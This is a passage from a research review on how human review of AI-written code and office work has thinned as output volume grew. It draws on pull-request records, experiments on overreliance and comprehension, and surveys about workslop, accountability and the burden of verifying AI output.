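The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive review, judged by written comments, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. These percentages don't show how the totals changed, because the volume of pull requests had tripled. The table converts them into approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled before the target.

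| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

By this measure, people did considerably more substantive review than before, but the volume grew much faster. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

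People can almost certainly review more than three changes a month. The median Google developer in 2018 reviewed about four a week, though that figure includes reviews without comments. Something other than a lack of time probably kept the number low. The target may have contributed, because it counted merged pull requests but not reviews.

Reviewers who approve without commenting may also be more likely than before to have read the code properly. AI comments on five pull requests in six, so a human reviewer may find that the obvious remarks have already been made and have nothing to add. The fall in substantive review is therefore probably larger than the fall in reading. The rise in pull requests with no human review is harder to explain this way. In April 2026, 32% of pull requests had no human review and about 16% had no AI review, so between about 16% and 32% were reviewed only by AI.

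At the company, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge for merged pull requests rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. It fell because the company merged more changes without substantive human review. For pull requests that did receive such a review, the 90th percentile peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

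He and colleagues can't say how much of this shift AI caused. Their output estimates compare developers with one another, but their review figures follow a single company over time, and more AI code, a new target and new approval rules all arrived there within a year. They also consider the company unusually well suited to AI because it had many new projects and no cap on spending. Its output gains are therefore probably above average, and the strain on its reviewers may be too.

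### Changes with one reader or none

Public projects offer a wider but rougher view. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 pull requests from agents, merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026. The projects belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Of the pull requests, 44.3% had no human reviewer.

The rate of human review ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code, but there were too few cases to compare agents reliably. Cursor's 87.5% and the 37.5% for Google's Jules could be seven and three pull requests out of eight, although the groups may have been larger. Even the overall rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, assuming the sample is random.

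Amplifying also reports a median time to merge of 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex and 17 minutes for Devin, an agent that works alone. That is enough time to read a small fix but not to study a large change. Only 17.5% of pull requests from Jules and 40.8% of those from Codex touched the tests. Many changes need no new test, but when an agent adds behaviour without one, the automated checks probably don't cover it.

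A sample of merged changes also leaves out changes that people read and rejected. Studies cited by He and colleagues found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, but merge the accepted ones faster. Including the rejected changes might therefore raise the share of changes that someone looked at.

Whether a change had an independent review also depends on who counts as its author. Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct a date format, reads the result and merges it. The developer is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but has merged their own work without independent review if the agent counts as a tool, like a spell checker.

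Whether GitHub's records show a human review depends largely on which account opened the pull request. When an agent opens it from its own account, the developer who assigned the task can appear as the reviewer. When the agent runs on the developer's computer and the developer submits the result, GitHub doesn't record any reading they did beforehand as a review. This might explain part of the gap in human review rates between GitHub Copilot (78.3%) and Claude Code, but it can't explain all of it, because Devin, which also opens pull requests from its own account, had a rate of only 41.7%.

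A company that wants to report a high rate of review has a reason to call the agent the author, because the developer can then count as the reviewer. But the developer chose the task and wrote the instructions, so if the instructions rest on a misunderstanding, the developer probably shares it. A colleague seeing the change for the first time is more likely to ask why it is needed.

Counting the people who have read a change avoids the argument about labels. When a developer merges a change written by their own agent, at most one person has read it, instead of the usual two, regardless of who counts as the author. The same is true of most pull requests without human review at the company that He and colleagues studied, where about 90% of all pull requests were marked as AI-written by the end of the study period. A review there had to come from someone other than the author, so the records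 can't show whether the developers who submitted the unreviewed changes had read them.

### Why the records disagree

The amount of extra work is probably the main reason. The reviewer in the earlier queueing example could check ten items a day properly and received eight. The 35.7% increase in Woodruff's summary would raise the eight to about eleven. A team can absorb this by moving some of the hours it saves on coding to review, and the estimated shift in labour suggests that firms did so. At the company with the target, each reviewer's load doubled. In the example, that would mean sixteen items a day, which would take nearly thirteen hours to check properly.

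Timing may also explain the difference. The company with the target had its own slow phase in 2025, before more of its changes began to bypass human review. Many firms in the Jellyfish data may still be in one. If so, their review times will eventually fall too, and this will look like progress. The economists could test this by checking whether the firms whose pull requests grew fastest already have a smaller share of changes with human comments.

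Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The average number of comments per pull request can rise while fewer pull requests get any. For example, four of ten pull requests might get ten comments in total, and later two of ten might get seven each. The average would rise from 1 to 1.4, while the share with comments would halve.

Something like this seems to have happened at the company with the target. In one regression by He and colleagues, the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests rose by roughly 40% or more after the target was announced, apart from any effect of the developer's own adoption of AI. That is close to the 38.6% rise across firms in the November version of the Harvard paper, yet the share of pull requests with a substantive review fell by almost half. Some of the added comments may be replies to AI reviewers, and average comments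 can rise even while the number of changes that nobody discussed grows.

They also found that, after the target, AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. These figures compare pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. The result suggests that AI code got closer scrutiny than other code, but it leaves out the decline in review that affected both over time.

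Measurement doesn't fully explain the results, because reviewers at the Jellyfish firms do seem to have sent more work back. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision, which a few heavily discussed changes alone couldn't produce. Woodruff suspects that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, which would make them a poor guide to firms that keep no such records. At the company with the target, by contrast, AI-labelled changes went through no more rounds of review than others.

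The records suggest that overload does not always turn review into a formality. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument for a responsibility vacuum depends on the assumption that a company's incentives favour speed over careful checking. Many of the Jellyfish firms apparently let work wait and accepted a much smaller gain in finished work than in code. The company with the target had stronger reasons to keep merging, and its silent approvals and unreviewed changes multiplied. Nominal review seems likely when high volume is combined with pressure to merge, and much less certain when a company has only one of the two.

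Even at that company, reviewers kept commenting on about as many changes as before, though they let more through without comment. The records don't show a sudden collapse of understanding. The pattern resembles the selective reading in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, which also predicts that reviewers spend less time on each change they do review. The logs can't show whether that happened, because they record how long a change was open, not how long anyone spent reading it. They also can't show whether automated checks displace reading, because AI review and the volume of code grew together.

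### What reverts and bug tickets miss

Nearly a third of changes have no human review, but neither study found a clear increase in faults. At the company with the target, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the November results that Woodruff summarises, bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, and the estimate was a slight decrease. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught enough of the faults, or the human reviews that disappeared had not been catching many.

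But reverts could stay rare even if faults became common. A developer who finds a fault in yesterday's change can submit a repair instead of reverting the change, and this is more attractive when an agent can write the repair in minutes. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall and 1.4 times as many reverts. They can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

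The researchers checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes. In the week after merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so most of the difference seems to come from developers being busier. The test is coarse because it misses repairs by anyone else and doesn't show whether a fix touched the same code. Other research the paper cites found that agents' code was rewritten more than code written by people.

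A total can also grow while the rate stays stable. At the company with the target, the number of reverts per developer rose, even though reverts didn't rise as a share of all changes.

Bug tickets, like any count of errors, leave out those nobody has found, such as a hidden security hole. A crooked button also counts the same as a six-hour payment system failure, and many teams log outages in a separate system. Serious outages are so rare compared with bug reports that they could double without noticeably changing the total. The Harvard paper has no data on incidents, as Woodruff points out.

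Neither measure detects lost understanding. Software can run for months without trouble when nobody knows how part of it works. When that part breaks, a repair that should take two hours takes two days, and the log records the delay but not the reason. People who already know the code do most of the reviewing, so each change that nobody reads leaves fewer people able to review the next one. Companies could look for lost understanding by comparing how long similar repairs take in code that a colleague reviewed closely and in code that only its author, or nobody, had read.

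## Experiments on how well people check and understand AI output

Silent approvals nearly tripled at the company that He and colleagues studied, but the logs don't show how many faults those approvals let through. Experimenters can measure this because they plant the faults and know how many there are. The evidence on understanding comes from software, while much of the evidence on checking comes from other tasks, including puzzles, job applications and image search.

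### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that tempt the solver into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people want to say ten.

Of the 359 participants in the first study, about a third worked alone. The rest could consult a ChatGPT window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short justification. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer without thinking it through "cognitive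 surrender".

The 80% figure is too high as a measure of the chatbot's influence, since many people would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so if having access to it made no difference on the rest, consulting a faulty answer lowered their accuracy by roughly 27 percentage points. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

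These participants were trying to solve puzzles and had not been asked to look for errors, as a reviewer would be. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested something closer to review with 35 students, academics and professional developers. They planted small faults in short pieces of Java code, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them. In code they had never seen, participants found 66.9% of the faults. About one in eight of the places they marked had no fault.

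Participants missed a third of the faults even though they knew the code contained some, had a description of what it should do, and had unlimited time to check a single short method. Someone reviewing an agent's 500-line pull request may have a description, but has none of the other advantages.

### Whether better AI gets less scrutiny

A reviewer who knows that the AI is usually right has less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a threshold for checking, like the one in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, except that the AI's accuracy, rather than the queue, changes how much people check. When the AI is more accurate, people check fewer job applications because more of them have too small a chance of error to be worth the effort. Total accuracy can therefore fall even as the AI improves.

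To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job. They had to identify candidates with strong mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from the candidates' scores in an international skills survey. Recruiters got either no AI advice or advice from one of three systems, and those with AI advice were told how accurate their system was. The table gives approximate results for the last 32 applications, which followed a practice phase with feedback.

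| AI advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75–76% | 30 |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74–75% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, a clear difference. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a second measure, which also gave credit for well-placed confidence, recruiters with the weaker AI did better, but the result was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

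Popular accounts have overstated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's data, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One result in the table fits the "asleep at the wheel" story poorly. Recruiters with the stronger AI were about ten points less accurate than the AI alone, so they must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. Even the recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time got 15% of their decisions wrong. More effort would have helped only if they had also become better at telling which advice to reject. Better AI probably does make people check less, but this experiment is weak evidence that it makes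 people and AI less accurate together.

### Why rare errors are hard

The stronger AI in that experiment was wrong on about five of 32 applications, often enough to keep an attentive recruiter suspicious. Good AI output may contain far fewer errors. Suppose that one item in 100 is faulty and that a reviewer catches 70% of the faults. In 1,000 items, the reviewer finds seven of the ten faults and misses three. The reviewer rarely learns which three, because missed faults are discovered only if they cause trouble and somebody traces it to them.

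If each review takes 48 minutes, as in the earlier queueing example, the reading takes 800 hours, or about 114 hours for each fault found. Approving everything unread would have been right 99% of the time, and reading everything raises that to 99.7%. If the reviewer also objects to 5% of the sound items, colleagues will see about 50 mistaken objections alongside the seven correct ones, which gives the reviewer a reason to object less.

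It would also be hard to notice if the reviewer got worse. Someone who caught only half of the faults would find five instead of seven over the same 100 working days. The number of faults in a batch of 1,000 typically varies by about three by chance, so neither the reviewer nor a manager could conclude much from the drop.

The 70% in this example is close to what psychologists have found in visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In later work, Wolfe and colleagues attribute it mainly to people wanting more evidence before they report a rare target, rather than to being less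 able to see it.

If code review worked the same way, better AI would still reduce the number of missed faults as long as the volume stayed the same. If 10% of 1,000 items have faults, a reviewer who misses 16% of the faults lets 16 through. If 1% have faults, a reviewer who misses 30% of them lets three through. But if the volume also rose eightfold, as the amount of code merged by a typical Anthropic engineer did, the reviewer would let 24 through.

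It is uncertain whether judging code works the same way as searching an image, since a search takes seconds and judging code means working out what it does. The experiments with AI advice don't settle the matter, because they used far too many errors. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Oertel and colleagues put four or five faults into every method. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the AI was almost always wrong, and according to the paper, the effect of usually correct advice remains untested. People might follow a reliable system even more readily, though they would also be right to follow it more often.

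### Time pressure and long sessions

In their second study, Shaw and Nave gave half of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its faulty advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

The time limit made people less able to solve the puzzles without the advice. Across all three studies, people who consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one about a fifth of the time, but under the time limit they did so only 6% of the time. They were also more likely to reject the faulty answer and still get the puzzle wrong, although the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which exaggerates the effect. Reviewers who only have to send work back may just need to notice that something is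 off, though it's hard to justify sending work back without some idea of what would be right.

Neither this study nor Dell'Acqua's varied how many items people had to check, so they provide little evidence about the effect of volume. Dell'Acqua did compare the first 16 scored applications with the last 16. In the first 16, recruiters with the weaker AI spent 12.5 seconds longer on each application than recruiters with no AI. In the last 16, they spent 7.8 seconds longer, a drop of more than a third within a session of about an hour. Their accuracy didn't fall, perhaps because they had become more efficient.

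Professionals who review all day have some advantages over these participants and some disadvantages. They usually know the system, can ask the author a question, and will have to deal with the consequences of a bad decision. But they also have meetings and interruptions, and have seen the AI be right for months. Laboratory tasks can show that a deadline or a more accurate AI changes how people check, since random assignment rules out most other explanations. They can't show what share of errors a tired engineer catches on the ninth pull request of the day. The records of patent examiners who get less time after a promotion are better evidence about sustained pressure, even though the promotions weren't random.

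### Understanding code that AI wrote

When an agent has written a change, the company may rely on the developer who supervised it to understand the result. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues shows how much understanding a person keeps when AI does part of the writing. Each participant wrote one short method by hand and another with help from an AI chat, then searched for faults in both and in code they had never seen. They found 88.5% of the faults in the handwritten code, 80% in the AI-assisted code and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, finding one fault took an estimated 33 seconds in handwritten code, 42 in AI-assisted code and 87 in unfamiliar code.

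People who had worked with the chat knew the code much better than a stranger would, but not as well as if they had written it. They saved about ten minutes of programming and lost only half a minute when searching for faults. That looks worthwhile, but the code consisted of single methods that participants had seen the same day, and they had to prompt the AI and fit its code into the program themselves. An agent takes over much of that work too. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

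In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers, larger tasks such as adding features to a Snake game. Each participant did one task with AI and one without, with up to 75 minutes for each. An AI model then wrote questions about each person's code, which participants answered with the code in front of them. The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without, but the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for task and experience, understanding was about 6 percentage points lower with AI, with a plausible range from 1 to 11.

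That is a small loss given that the AI users did more than twice the work. Because they were questioned on more code, they may well have understood more code in total than the others. But they also produced more code that they couldn't explain. The loss was greatest where AI helped most. On a task that involved writing tests from scratch, master's students using AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those without it. Only about a dozen students did that task, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

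People seem to understand their code less when they use a coding agent than when they use a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built websites with one or the other. The agent users submitted more accurate code but did substantially worse on questions about it. When they later had to extend their websites without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot users, despite starting from more accurate code. Novices with an agent also submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. Reviewers can therefore no longer take good code as a sign that its author knows how it works.

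*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that people working on an existing program got more done with GitHub Copilot, with no clear change in how well they understood the program. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. The study was small and could have missed a moderate loss of understanding.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who extended it without AI. These developers took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the original author had used AI. The data come from late 2024, before coding agents were common, and one of the quality measures is a product of Borg's employer,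 CodeScene.

This result is consistent with the losses in the other experiments. Borg and colleagues tested only people who hadn't written the code, whether or not it was AI-assisted. Their result suggests that AI-assisted code was no harder for newcomers to work with. The experiments on authors suggest that authors who use AI lose some of their advantage over newcomers. A company's code could be both hard to work with and unfamiliar to everyone on the team, or it could be readable but still unfamiliar.

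### Skill and ownership

To test whether people who use AI learn less from their work, Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a code library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Osmani. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the difference as 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), a fairly large effect, and notes that the AI users were not significantly faster. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that the gap was widest on questions about debugging. Finding out why code fails is a large part of a reviewer's job.

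The result supports the assumption about learning behind the "missing junior loop", but the study covered only a single session, so it can't show whether the gap would grow or close over a year on the job. AI users who asked for explanations or put conceptual questions to the assistant did better than those who just had it write code. They chose to work that way, so they may have done better because they were more curious engineers.

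People also feel less ownership of AI-assisted work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT regarded 44.6% of their submitted code as their own, compared with 80.8% among students who could use only Google. Eleven of the 29 ChatGPT users would have listed ChatGPT as co-author or main author. The students may just be describing accurately who wrote the code, and feeling like the author is different from being willing to answer for the result.

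In a class survey, *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) asked 33 students about software they had built with coding agents. Of these, 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, and 55% could not have changed it without the agent. Students who had read more of the agent's code reported more knowledge of it (a moderate correlation of 0.35) and more ownership (0.43, also moderate). The survey can't show which came first, since students who already felt responsible may have read more. Rules that make people show they understand a change before it is merged are based on the assumption that the reading comes first.

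### What made people check better

In Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the faulty AI answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct AI answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Because they received both payment and feedback, it is unclear which of them worked. Companies can't give reviewers immediate feedback on faults that nobody has found yet, though they can reward careful review.

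A company can plant errors in the AI output that its reviewers check. In a 2007 follow-up to the visual search experiment, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted long runs of images, few of which contained a target, with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This kept people alert to rare targets in the following runs, which gave no feedback.

Making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer also helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting AI advice on healthier meals to 199 people. Participants accepted less wrong advice when they had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They liked the most effective methods least.

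Explanations alone don't reliably help people check AI output, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found in experiments with mazes that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. For code, this suggests that a failing example or a short list of changed behaviours would help reviewers more than a paragraph about why the change is correct.

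Making an independent judgement first takes time that an overloaded reviewer doesn't have. If it added ten minutes to a 48-minute review, the reviewer would get through about eight items a day instead of ten.

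## What reviewers and managers report

A log records that someone approved a change, but not whether they understood it, felt rushed, or expected to be held responsible if it failed. Researchers have to ask people about that. Companies that sell a remedy have done much of this research so far, and people can misjudge how well they check. But the answers cover finance and general office work, where there are few records of review.

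### Approving the gist

In November 2026, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

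This is consistent with the finding that nearly a third of changes at one company had no human review, since an engineer there could truthfully have answered "most". Respondents may also have counted developers reading their own agent's code before submitting it, which the logs don't record.

Respondents were much less sure how well they understood the code. 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Reviewers have probably always approved some code without following every line, so the 58% is hard to interpret without a figure from before AI. Respondents' comparison of AI-generated and human-written changes is more useful. Only 26% were very confident that they understand the AI-generated ones as thoroughly.

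Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much it could break, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Bartolucci and Vivo's model of selective reading depends on reviewers knowing which changes those are.

CodeRabbit has an obvious interest in one of the headline results, that 45% of respondents call review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More respondents said reviews had slowed since they adopted AI (38%) than said reviews had sped up (25%), and Chen and Stratton also found slower reviews in company records. Those records don't cover understanding, so the answers about it lack this outside support.

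People who volunteer for such surveys may also differ from those who don't. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, recruited partly from its own user forum for the survey it describes in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* The survey got more than 1,100 replies, which reduces random error but doesn't make the forum's users typical of developers in general.

### Who answers when no person reads the code

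LeadDev also asked who is accountable for code in production when one AI agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Respondents chose the person who requested the change in 48% of answers and the person who approved it in 14%.

The 14% is weak evidence of how engineers see a human reviewer who signs off, because in this scenario an agent reviews the change and a system merges it, so it isn't clear that any person approved it. No single answer had a majority.

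Engineers agree more readily on the general principle. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by a Business Finland project, surveyed 44 software practitioners in nine organisations. It found that 32 thought developers should be accountable for AI-generated code, and 39 wanted humans to keep control of final decisions. The sample is small, and the response rate is unknown because employers passed on the invitations. "Developers should be accountable" is also easy to endorse because it doesn't specify which developer, whereas LeadDev's respondents had to choose someone.

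Holding the requester accountable is reasonable, since they at least know why the change exists. But CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that anyone can now go from an idea to code, so the requester may not be able to read it. In that case, the code would have a named person accountable for it, but the responsibility vacuum would remain because that person couldn't check it.

Only 14% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation has clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organisation applies its guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said it leaves the decision to each team. Reviewers in most of these organisations may not know what their approval is supposed to certify.

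### The expert as bottleneck

*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, gives a vivid account of what reviewers face outside software. It draws on an industry panel they held for business students and on conversations with organisations. Tate and Yang don't report how many people they heard from or how they chose them, so the account shows what can happen but not how often.

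They describe "content creators" who prompt AI for proposals and reports, sometimes on subjects they know little about, and send the results to experts for a "sanity check". A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. The expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it, and can't rely on the creator to explain the difficult parts.

Tate and Yang say that creators used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and reviewers 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. The shares could reverse even if each report takes the reviewer no longer than before. Suppose a report used to take the creator eight hours and the reviewer two. If the creator now needs half an hour and the reviewer still needs two hours, the reviewer does 80% of the work. In that case, reviewers would be overloaded mainly because far more reports arrive. If they also have to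 rewrite each report, as Tate and Yang describe, their load grows both because there are more reports and because each one takes longer.

Some reviewers cope by deciding to "let it go". Tate and Yang also heard of burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among the experts. When an expert leaves, the replacement may be a more junior colleague who trusts AI output more and approves it faster.

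Managers add to the pressure. One at a large multinational told the researchers that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Even if the amount of work stayed the same, each remaining engineer would be responsible for four times as much.

### Workslop and its critics

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but is unhelpful, poor or off the mark. The term became popular through a survey of full-time US desk workers by Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, which sells staff coaching and development. BetterUp ran the survey online in August and September 2025. It gives the sample as 1,150, but BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* also gives 1,004. Forty percent of respondents believed they had received workslop in the past month. Managers reported it more often (54%) than non-managers (38.5%).

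Respondents said they spent an average of an hour and 51 minutes on each instance of workslop. BetterUp converts this into $186 a month per employee and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for 10,000 people comes to about $22 million a year. The figures do fit if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average cost about $75 a month per employee.

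Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects to the survey question. The question covered work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low in quality, or seemed to lack effort. It didn't cover good AI work, time saved, or how much poor work colleagues had produced without AI. The people who send workslop might have sent something just as bad anyway. About 10% of respondents said that workslop made the sender seem more capable or trustworthy, which Collins takes as a sign of careless answers.

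He is right that the survey can't show a net cost, though people who send poor work can now send much more of it.

Estimates of how many people send workslop also depend on the wording. BetterUp reports that 53% admit some of their own work may be workslop. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18% of AI users admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. In RNZ's *What is workslop?*, one of the researchers describes the 53% as a share of those who had received workslop. If only recipients answered the question, that 53% would be about 21% of the whole sample, much closer to Axios' 18%.

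Colleagues resent doing checks that the sender should have done. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) said AI moves work to the recipient. One complained about documents that arrive with a note asking the reader to verify them: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has made a similar complaint about people sending colleagues unreviewed AI output.

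When senders didn't explain how they had handled AI output, recipients looked for signs of human attention and lost trust in the sender if they found none. Senders can fake those signs. A worker in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) described editing AI-written reports and perhaps adding a grammatical error so that colleagues would know a human was involved.

People also have a reason to hide their use of AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. The chance that supervisors trusted the report was 68% if the employee had not used AI and 24% if the employee had. If a company asks staff to label AI output so that reviewers check it more carefully, staff who comply may damage their own reputations.

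### The verification burden

Checking takes effort even when the work turns out to be good. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, writes about this "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay that the Kansas Press Association republished. She describes it as the mental effort of regaining authority over work that a person has partly delegated but must still answer for.

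A writer can usually tell when a draft is good enough, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when to stop looking. Finding an error starts another round of correction and rechecking, while a checker who finds nothing has nothing to show for the time. Feigh argues that employers who hold staff accountable for AI-assisted work must also give them the time, training and authority to verify it.

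Interviews with small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, reported in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), suggest that the burden falls on small companies too. AI drafts became valuable mainly after workers had made them safe to send to clients by checking them, working out where the content came from, and deciding which tasks not to give to AI.

Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects several surveys in which software vendors tried to measure how many hours people spend checking AI output.

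| Company that ran the survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Finance professionals | 48% spend 15 or more hours a week on verification |
| Foxit | Executives | Save 4 h 36 min a week with AI, spend 4 h 20 min checking it |
| Foxit | Other users | Save 3 h 36 min a week, spend 3 h 50 min checking |
| Workday | Employees | Rework offsets about 37% of the time AI saves |

The hours differ so much that the surveys probably don't measure the same thing. Finance staff spent much of their time verifying figures long before AI, and Sage's total may include some of that work. Foxit's finding that AI saves almost no time depends on how respondents understood "saved", because those who had already subtracted their checking time would have it subtracted twice. Feigh, too, says the research doesn't establish a universal verification "tax".

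Sage also found that 71% of the finance leaders it surveyed said they would veto a tool that was 99% accurate if it couldn't produce a readable account of its reasoning for every decision. Only 4% said that the accuracy of the final output is all that matters. The tool was hypothetical, so the 71% figure may overstate how many would veto it in practice. Still, someone who has to explain a figure to the board needs to know how it was reached, as well as that it is very likely right.

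### How well people know their own checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. These findings are compatible, because someone who checks nine outputs in ten belongs in both groups. Neither figure measures the share of outputs that people check, which a company would need to know.

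People can also be sincerely wrong about how they work. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to doubt self-reports. People probably judge their understanding even less accurately than their speed, because they can time their work, but nothing in ordinary work regularly tests their understanding. Some of LeadDev's very confident 26% may therefore be mistaken. The reviewers who admitted to gaps are somewhat more believable, since admitting gaps doesn't make them look good.

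Few companies collect the data that would correct such mistakes. In LeadDev's survey, 24% of respondents said their organisation tracks no code review metrics. More said it tracks its AI use in tokens (30%) than faults that reach production (22%).

### A research sprint

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) compared what people said about their checking with what observers saw. Twelve AI researchers at Microsoft formed three teams, and each team had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper using any of four AI tools. A silent observer with each team noted what the AI produced and whether the team accepted, changed or rejected it.

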